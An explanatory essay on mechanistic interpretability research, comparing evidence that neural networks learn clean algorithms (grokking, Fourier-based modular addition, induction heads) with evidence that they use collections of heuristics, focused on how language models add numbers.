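A more ambitious argument, meant to explain why training works at all, is that training a deep network is a tractable form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples. Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version in the 1960s. His learner considers every program that could have produced its data and trusts short programs more than long ones, halving a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out, but proponents suggest that gradient descent arrives at similar solutions by a completely different route.

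Proponents use "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. A lookup table isn't a program in this sense, because it treats each complete input as a separate case.

To approximate an arbitrary smooth function to a fixed accuracy, a network needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Real networks succeed with far fewer, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. That structure is plausibly compositional, with each function built from simpler ones. Networks can reproduce any circuit of logic gates without being much larger than the circuit. Mathematicians have also constructed functions, usually with a step-by-step structure, that deep networks can represent compactly but shallow ones cannot.

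The rest concerns generalization, meaning success on examples outside the training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on real labels, and it did well on new images. When they trained the same kind of network on random labels, it memorised them almost perfectly but learned nothing that helped with new images. This makes sense if training tends to find short programs, because a fairly short program can produce the real labels but not random ones.

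Both points show that networks exploit structure in their data, but a large collection of heuristics would do that too. Rules such as "pointed ears favour cat" also work on real labels and are useless on random ones. Proponents also admit that programs are discrete while weights are continuous, so there is no obvious point at which the mechanism changes as the weights move gradually from one program to another. They also admit that they cannot explain how gradient descent, which uses only local information, finds short programs when a general search for them is impractically slow. The argument therefore depends heavily on cases where researchers have examined a network's internals and found a program.

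### Modular addition and grokking

The best example for this view is modular addition, in which numbers return to 0 after reaching a maximum. In addition modulo 113, they return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables for operations like this one, mostly modulo 97. They gave each number to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training examples almost perfectly in under a thousand training steps, but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half. They named this delayed improvement grokking.

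Grokking alone is not evidence of a clean algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical models, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks like those of Power and colleagues. The delayed generalization shows that the network's solution changed, but researchers have to look inside the network to identify the new solution.

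Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks trained on addition modulo 113. Their main network was a transformer with one attention layer and one multi-layer perceptron layer of 512 units. The attention layer had four heads, each of which moved its own selection of information between positions. The input was a, b and an equals sign, and the network gave its answer at the equals sign.

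There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them, about 3,800, for training and kept the rest for testing. They trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100% while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%.

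### Adding by rotation

The mechanism that they found inside works by turning numbers into angles. Place the numbers from 0 to P − 1 at equal distances around a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/P

and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go around the circle once, and with k = 2 they go around twice. Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. The roll-over happens automatically, because going up by P adds k complete turns and ends at the same point.

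The network first looks up each input's position on the circle, as the values cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These come directly from the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers.

It then combines the two positions using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This step requires multiplying one input's values by the other's, which weighted sums cannot do. An attention head can approximate this multiplication because it scales the information it moves by an amount that depends on the inputs. The multi-layer perceptron layer performs the rest of the multiplication.

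Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit. For one frequency, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and this step needs only a weighted sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns. Since P is prime and k is not a multiple of it, that happens only when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

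A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through. Take a = 5 and b = 4, whose sum is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With k = 1 each number is worth 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) ≈ (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) ≈ (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

which is the position of the number 2, at 102.9°. The candidates then score as follows:

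| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The first frequency alone gives the correct answer, 2, the highest score, but only by 0.38 over its neighbours. Adding the second frequency raises the margin to 1.60, and adding the third raises it to 3.50.

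With a modulus of 113, a single frequency scores the correct answer only slightly above the highest-scoring wrong answers. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so using both frequencies rules it out. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

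Each of the five frequencies is an exact method on its own, in that its highest score always belongs to the right answer, so adding their scores together does not make the network a bag of heuristics. The extra frequencies only protect the answer from small errors elsewhere in the network. Within each frequency, the steps must run in order, since the network can't score the candidates before it has combined the angles. The whole procedure takes a few lines to write down and is right for every pair. It therefore passes all three tests for a clean algorithm.

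### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with evidence from the weights, the activations and experiments that removed parts of the computation. Only six frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later layers made significant use of five. The output weights, which turn the activity of the 512 units into scores for the 113 candidates, were almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the weights.

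The activations also matched the account's predictions. Each of the ten patterns in the output weights defines a combination of units, which should vary with a and b as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

Nanda and colleagues ran a more demanding test by removing parts of the computation. When they removed the ten patterns from the activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. When they kept the ten patterns and removed everything else, the loss fell to half its original value.

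That improvement is good evidence that the trigonometric mechanism produces the network's answers. It also shows that the account is simpler than the network, which contained something that slightly interfered with those answers. And 79 of the 512 units didn't fit the single-frequency description well. Even in this best case, Nanda and colleagues explained nearly all of the network's behaviour but not every part of the network.

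Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies. Other training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

### The mechanism before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check saved copies of the network to see when the mechanism had formed. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly ahead of a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when the network's scores keep only the components that the trigonometric mechanism uses. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed from the scores.

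For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training pairs. Excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network didn't need the five frequencies to get these pairs right.

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and test pairs stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The rise in excluded loss means that the network was coming to depend on the trigonometric mechanism for answers it already had right. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that, until then, noise from the memorised solution had drowned out the general one.

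For thousands of epochs, therefore, the network implemented both a lookup table and a clean algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between these two kinds of circuit, and hypothesizes that no other kind matters for the loss in modular addition. A larger network might have more than two competing solutions, and one might never replace the others. Someone who stopped training the main network at epoch 9,000 might also have concluded that it had failed.

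Nanda and colleagues point out that their measures can't predict when a jump will occur. They also designed the measures around this mechanism, so nobody could have computed them before identifying the mechanism.

### Induction heads

Researchers have also found at least one general mechanism in language models, the induction head, which is an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Marlow Finch" and the word "Marlow" later appears again. A head in an earlier layer has already attached to each word a record of the word before it. The induction head finds the word whose record matches "Marlow", which is "Finch", and makes "Finch" a more likely continuation. The same two steps work for almost any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

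Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that he and his colleagues first found this circuit in small models consisting of only two attention layers, and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This is better evidence for a general mechanism than a result from any single toy task, though today's largest models are far bigger.

The evidence about what these heads contribute is weaker. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main way language models learn from the text in their prompt. They had strong causal evidence only for small models without multi-layer perceptron layers. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

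Induction heads can also be classed as either a clean algorithm or a heuristic, depending on which function the researcher assigns to them at Marr's computational level. The two steps are a clean algorithm for continuing a repeated sequence, but a heuristic for predicting text, because the word that followed "Marlow" last time may not follow it now.

### Small tasks with neat solutions

The main objection to this evidence is that the tasks are tiny and were bound to have a neat solution. Modular addition has exactly the structure of rotations around a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that the Fourier method (the breakdown into sines and cosines) is specific to modular addition, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no analytical algorithm to look for. If researchers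 choose a task because it has an elegant solution, finding that solution in a network reveals little about what networks learn on tasks without one.

Power and colleagues' own results give some support to this. Their networks memorized the examples of x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 but never generalized within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. But they did generalize on an operation that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even. That rule has two cases, so good performance on unseen data doesn't require a single uniform procedure.

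Nanda and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work even for one small circuit.

Defenders of the view can reply that the researchers did not know which solution they would find. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, first noticed unexpected periodic patterns inside the network, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. This is an exception to the usual practice of starting from a known algorithm. The algorithm uses textbook trigonometric identities, but few programmers would use them to add whole numbers.

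They can also point to InceptionV1, which is neither tiny nor trained on a task with a known neat solution. This example is a good answer to the objection that readable circuits exist only in toy models, and it supports the weak claim. It supports the strong claim much less, since Olah and colleagues examined only parts of the network, and some of what they found was separate cases and heuristics.

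Defenders of the strong claim usually reply that researchers haven't yet learned to read most networks. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that runs old video games, for example by disabling transistors one at a time to see which games stopped working. They learned little about how the chip works, even though it runs programs. One transistor may help keep the score, draw a character and play a sound, so its role looks messy to anyone studying transistors. On this view, networks like the one that adds modulo 113 are exceptional only because their small size and heavy weight decay made their algorithms easy to see.

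The microprocessor shows that a messy set of parts can run a clean program, so unreadable units alone don't prove that a network lacks an algorithm. But a collection of heuristics would look just as messy, so the mess isn't evidence of a hidden program either. Jonas and Kording knew there was a program their analysis could miss because engineers had designed the chip to run one.

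## The view that networks are collections of heuristics

Other researchers think most networks are as messy inside as they look. In their view, a network is a very large collection of small rules, each learned because it improved the predictions a little, and training rarely replaces them with one general procedure. The best evidence comes from arithmetic. Three research teams have studied how language models add whole numbers. One describes the ability as a bag of heuristics, another as a rotation, and the third as two parallel paths.

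### The heuristics hypothesis

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, states the view in its most general form. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network has learned from its training data. One example adds 5 to the feature for dogs based on the features for dog ears and a dog snout. Another writes "Professional Basketball Player" when the input names Michael Jordan. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

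The post claims that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a neural network computes, including any search or planning. Its author also claims, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

According to the post, a network generalizes by combining its heuristics in ways that never occurred in the training data, although people often associate heuristics with poor performance on new inputs. For example, a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. The rules for last digits need only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and a few dozen more rules could cover the rough size of the total. A network could learn each rule from many different sums and then combine several rules to compute a sum it had never seen.

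The post also proposes that researchers study heuristics instead of features. People who train sparse autoencoders often worry whether they have found the true features. For example, an autoencoder might produce a single feature for red triangles when the network represents redness and triangles separately. The post treats this as a side issue, because features matter only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics. A rule about red triangles is good enough if it correctly describes the computation and a person can understand it. The author concedes that looking for features first may still be the best way to find heuristics, in which case the proposal would change little in practice.

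A heuristic in the post's sense can be exact and can depend on the results of other heuristics. The network that adds modulo 113 by rotation would therefore count as a bag of heuristics, because each of its steps is a simple function. The author admits that a large enough bag can reproduce almost anything and calls this the theory's biggest weakness. The claim that people will be able to understand the resulting rules is easier to test.

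### Simple parts in an unreadable whole

That claim doesn't follow from the simplicity of the rules. A million simple heuristics might be as hard to understand as the logic gates in a processor, each of which is also simple.

Defenders can reply that nobody needs to understand all the heuristics at once. The post describes three degrees of success. The weakest is explaining a single forward pass, which the author guesses would take between a thousand and a million heuristics, with other language models helping to sort them. The next is knowing all the heuristics that a network uses for one task, and the best is knowing every heuristic in the network and how they combine.

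This reply makes the goal more realistic, but the post concedes that a list of the heuristics behind one answer may reveal nothing about how the network would treat a different input.

A better reply would limit how heuristics can combine. If each one depended on fewer than five others in the layer below and influenced fewer than five in the layer above, a person could understand each heuristic almost in isolation, which isn't true of the gates in a processor. The hypothesis would also be testable, because researchers could find networks that break the limit. The post sets no such limits, and its author is unsure how best to define a heuristic.

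The author also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers would probably report many simple rules even if networks also contained complicated structures, because simple rules are easier to find.

### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested a more specific claim on four language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt was a problem such as "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators. They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

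Both Llama models got 97% of the additions right, while Pythia-6.9B got 30% and GPT-J got 23%. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that a model answered correctly to find the mechanism.

They located the important components by activation patching. For instance, they ran Llama3-8B on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with its output on "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the model's answer moved from r = 158 towards r′ = 38:

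E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. If the replacement triples the probability of 38 and halves the probability of 158, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

Only a few attention heads had much effect. Each of the main ones copies information from a single position, such as the first number, to the equals sign. The multi-layer perceptron layers do most of the remaining computation. Probes could reliably recover the correct answer only at the equals sign, starting at layer 16 of 32 in Llama3-8B, so Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on the later layers at that position.

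They checked the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. They then computed N, the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, and compared the circuit with the full model and with a model in which every component had its average activation:

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(all averaged)) / (N(full model) − N(all averaged))

The result for addition was 0.97, using six attention heads. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. Nikankin and colleagues describe the average of 0.96 over the four operations as 96% of the model's performance, but it doesn't measure how many problems the circuit gets right. For example, if the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong answer scores 20, N is 0.95 even though the output is wrong.

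The analysis could be much finer at the level of individual neurons, the units of the multi-layer perceptron layers. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness, which left 3,200 neurons to explain for each operation.

### Sorting neurons into rules

A neuron multiplies a fixed list of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the model's running computation. Researchers can therefore check which problems activate a neuron and which answers its output weights boost. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is most active on subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

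After looking at many such patterns, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule:

- Range rules apply when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies between certain limits.
- Modulo rules apply when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder, for instance when the first number is even.
- Pattern rules apply when a number or the answer has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
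- Identical-operand rules apply when the two numbers are equal.
- Multi-result rules, which occur only in division, favour a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

An automatic procedure then compared each neuron with each rule. If a rule applied to k problems, the procedure took the k problems on which the neuron was strongest and gave the neuron the rule's label if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For rules that favour answers directly, the neuron's strength on a problem was its activation multiplied by the score that its output weights gave the correct answer. The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

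The threshold is harder to meet for some rules than for others. About one addition in ten has an answer ending in 5, so a neuron responding at random would score about 0.1 on that rule. It would score about 0.5 on the rule that the first number is even.

The labels can also exaggerate what a neuron detects. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the first number is above 80, and its activation always makes answers from 250 to 259 more likely. About 68% of the sums with answers in that range have a first number above 80, so the neuron could get the label for sums in the 250s even though the second number has no effect on its activation. It would still be a heuristic, but a much cruder one than its label suggests.

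### One sum by vote

The sum 187 + 68 = 255 shows how rough rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose three range rules favour answers from 230 to 260, from 240 to 270 and from 250 to 300, and a pattern rule favours answers ending in 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each rule give one vote to every answer it favours:

| Candidate answer | 230–260 | 240–270 | 250–300 | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
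| 155 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 245 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **255** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 265 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The rules pick out 255 only in combination. The three ranges overlap only from 250 to 260, and 255 is the only number in that overlap with the right last digit. It would tie with 265 without the first range rule, and with every other number from 250 to 260 without the last-digit rule.

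The rules are similar to ones that Nikankin and colleagues found. For example, one neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B matches both the range 240–270 and the range 250–300, and the ten numbers it favours most are 250 to 259. Real neurons contribute unequal amounts rather than equal votes, and a typical answer depends on many more of them.

### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on problems that fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit. On those problems, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

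They give two reasons why it didn't fall further. Some neurons respond to only a subset of the problems their label covers, and each answer depends on several kinds of rule, so the remaining rules can often still produce it. In the voting example, losing one range rule creates a tie, but the other rules still support 255.

In a second experiment, they took a single problem, worked out which rules should apply to it, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The labels therefore help predict which neurons matter for a given problem.

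But neither experiment shows that the rules are enough to produce the answers. To show this, researchers would have to replace each neuron with an idealised version of its rule and check whether the model still gave the same answers. The experiments also don't show how the neurons come to respond to the right sums. If late neurons write the answer, removing those that favour numbers near 255 should make the model worse at 187 + 68 whatever method the earlier layers used.

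The model's errors give the account only weak support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, not too few as they had suspected. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower when the model was wrong. This fits the idea that the model errs when its neurons' support for the correct answer is weak or incomplete, but it doesn't explain why the model gave one wrong answer rather than another.

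Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced, as the rotation method replaces memorised answers in small networks. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons from this set that were already present accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. Removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

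So there was no sign of a jump from one mechanism to another during this period. However, Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions right at the end of training, so its training may not resemble that of Llama3-8B, which adds far more accurately.

### Symbols, words and code

These experiments used only problems written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the problem is written as a word problem or as a line of Python code. The form affects accuracy. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B answered 96.9% of problems correctly when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

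Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each form in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, then selected those that ranked highly in all three forms. The overlap was greatest at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included lower-ranked neurons. For addition and subtraction, keeping only a large enough set of shared neurons in the later multi-layer perceptron layers preserved nearly all of the faithfulness. Removing the shared neurons reduced faithfulness sharply, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention layers and earlier layers were left intact, so the shared neurons were not doing the arithmetic on their own.

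In one experiment, they took problems that a model answered correctly in one form and incorrectly in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come mostly from the state of one shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. This is plausible, but the copied activations came from a run with the same numbers and the right answer, so copying them may have just transferred the answer. The experiment shows that the late neurons write answers in a common format, but not whether a bag of heuristics or an orderly procedure determined the answer beforehand.

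The labels were also less stable than the neurons. For addition in Llama-3-8B, only 53.9% of the shared neurons got exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Random relabelling would give about 5% for addition, so the agreement is well above chance, but a neuron's role depends partly on the form of the problem.

By their count, 1,813 of the 2,304 labels in Llama-3-8B for addition written in symbols, or 79%, describe the answer rather than the two numbers being added. A rule such as "the sum ends in 5" is useful only if some part of the network has already computed the sum's last digit. The later neurons may well promote the answer, but most of the labels don't explain how the network computed the information those neurons respond to.

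### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrate on that missing part. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. First they looked at how GPT-J represents a number before it begins to add, and found that its activations vary partly in a straight line and partly in repeating cycles. They describe the representation of a number a using nine quantities:

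a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalized helix. They propose that the models add by the Clock method, which adds the angles of two numbers as in the small networks that add modulo 113. For 36 + 59 this would give:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
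|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The last circle would determine both digits if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 can correct such errors because it separates neighbouring numbers by 36°. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195.

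There is good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the activations for one number into a run with a different number, the score of the correct answer rose by up to 8.34. Patching in a fitted helix instead of the real activations raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Fitting the helix to shuffled numbers removed the effect.

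They then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those from layer 19 onwards convert it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts when Kantamneni and Tegmark set the rest to their average activations. When they also replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted formulas made of straight lines and waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

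Replacing the inputs tests a description more strictly than removing neurons does, because the network then has to use values computed from the description. The test is still lenient, because each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers and includes waves in a + b as well as in a and b. The formula therefore already contains information about the sum that the network has to calculate.

The main gap in Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is that they couldn't isolate the addition itself, which they suspect uses trigonometric identities. They did find helices for the two input numbers and for their sum, but the sum's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also accept that a model could use the Clock method alongside others.

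*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the language models it examined have wave-like number representations. But it also reports that models trained from scratch on single-token addition can solve the task in several ways, and that the representation they learn depends on the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights). Finding circles in a model's number representations is therefore not enough to show that the model adds by rotating them.

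### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found the estimate and the remembered last digit using yet another method. They built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features stand in for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the rough path for 36 + 59, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds another for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

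The researchers saw the same trace when they asked Claude for the sum in conversation, just before Claude said it had carried the 1. The mismatch therefore isn't due to Claude doing the arithmetic differently in conversation.

The feature for 6 and 9 is much more general than a memory of one sum, since it was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the correct answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

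This result supports the idea that networks generalize by combining rules in new ways. The same rule for last digits works in a sum, a table and a citation, as long as another part of the model detects that addition is needed. The model can also use an intermediate result without outputting it. On "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 favoured 9 as an answer but also contributed to the steps that led to 27.

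### What the accounts share

The three accounts differ in almost everything that could affect their conclusions:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Llama3-8B; also Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J | Mainly GPT-J; also Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Numbers added | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99, plus a few wider examples |
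| Unit of analysis | Single neurons | Helices and the neurons that use them | Features of a replacement model |
| Behaviour explained | Circuit faithfulness of 0.97 for addition | About 75% of performance kept with fitted neuron inputs | No overall figure; traces of single prompts |

The 0.97 and 75% figures don't show that the heuristic account is more complete. The 0.97 measures whether Nikankin and colleagues found the components that matter, using their real activations. The 75% measures how well formulas can replace some of the activations.

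The teams may not have studied the same behaviour in GPT-J. The model answered 23% of additions correctly in Nikankin and colleagues' tests and 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which used smaller numbers and included instructions in the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so their account may not extend to three-digit sums.

Much of the disagreement is still about level of detail. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of addition features that Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude. It found single neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the sum, and traced their contribution to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues had already found such neurons, as the paper notes. The rules found in neurons and the features found in Claude therefore seem to be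 much the same thing, described with different tools.

A helix would also produce neurons that look like heuristics. If a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), that input is highest whenever the sum ends in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues would label the neuron a last-digit rule. If the input is cos(2π(a + b − 95)/100), it is positive for sums between 70 and 120, so the neuron would look like a range rule. Similarly, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 carry the information on Claude's last-digit path, while the straight line and the circle with period 100 can supply the rough total. Nikankin and colleagues accept that many heuristics use wave-like features as inputs, but they do not regard these features as the whole mechanism.

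### Where they conflict

The two accounts still disagree about what happens before the vote. In the Clock account, the network first builds one representation of the sum, which all the later neurons use. In the bag-of-heuristics account, different neurons compute different properties of the answer without a common intermediate result. By the tests of length, range and dependence, the Clock method is a clean algorithm for sums up to 198, at least when carried out precisely. The bag of heuristics is long and approximate, and its rules can run in almost any order. Nikankin and colleagues do allow for some order, because certain neurons prepare information for later ones instead of favouring answers directly.

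The design of GPT-J's neurons gives the Clock account some support. Each neuron's input is only a weighted sum of the preceding activations. A weighted sum can add a to b to give a rough total, but it can't turn separate circles for a and b into a circle for a + b. If late neurons respond to the last digit of the sum, earlier layers must have computed that digit.

This argument is weaker for the Llama models, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums. A single neuron can therefore combine properties of both numbers in one step, which reduces the need for a shared representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is why the sum's helix matters less in Llama3.1-8B. It may also explain part of the disagreement, since Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on a Llama model and Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly on GPT-J.

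A smaller conflict concerns the rules themselves. Nikankin and colleagues included remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13 in their modulo rules, and dropped 12 and 14 because no neurons matched them. A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 has four circles, none of them for multiples of 3 or 7. If neurons with such rules matter for addition, the four circles are an incomplete description of it.

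These studies don't rule out that networks can learn a procedure more like carrying. A model that produces a whole number as one token can't work through its digits one at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might give different results. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer specifically to add six-digit numbers and reverse-engineered the algorithms it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on both addition and subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both tasks.

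### An experiment to separate them

Intervening on the helix that represents the sum could test whether late neurons depend on a shared result. GPT-J is a good place to start because both teams studied it, and a Llama model would be a useful comparison. Both accounts would have to be tested on the same prompts, with numbers from 0 to 99.

A researcher could run the model on 36 + 59 and, after layer 18, change only the representation of the sum, rotating its circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by 180°, 216° and 108°. These rotations correspond to changing the last digit from 5 to 8. She would leave the straight line and the circle with period 100 unchanged, so the rough total would still be close to 95.

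If the late neurons share one representation, those for sums ending in 5 should become less active, those for sums ending in 8 should become more active, and the model should answer 98. If they get their information separately, many should continue to favour 95. The proportion of neurons that switch would indicate how much of the mechanism the Clock account describes. A mixed result is quite possible, especially in a model that uses several methods.

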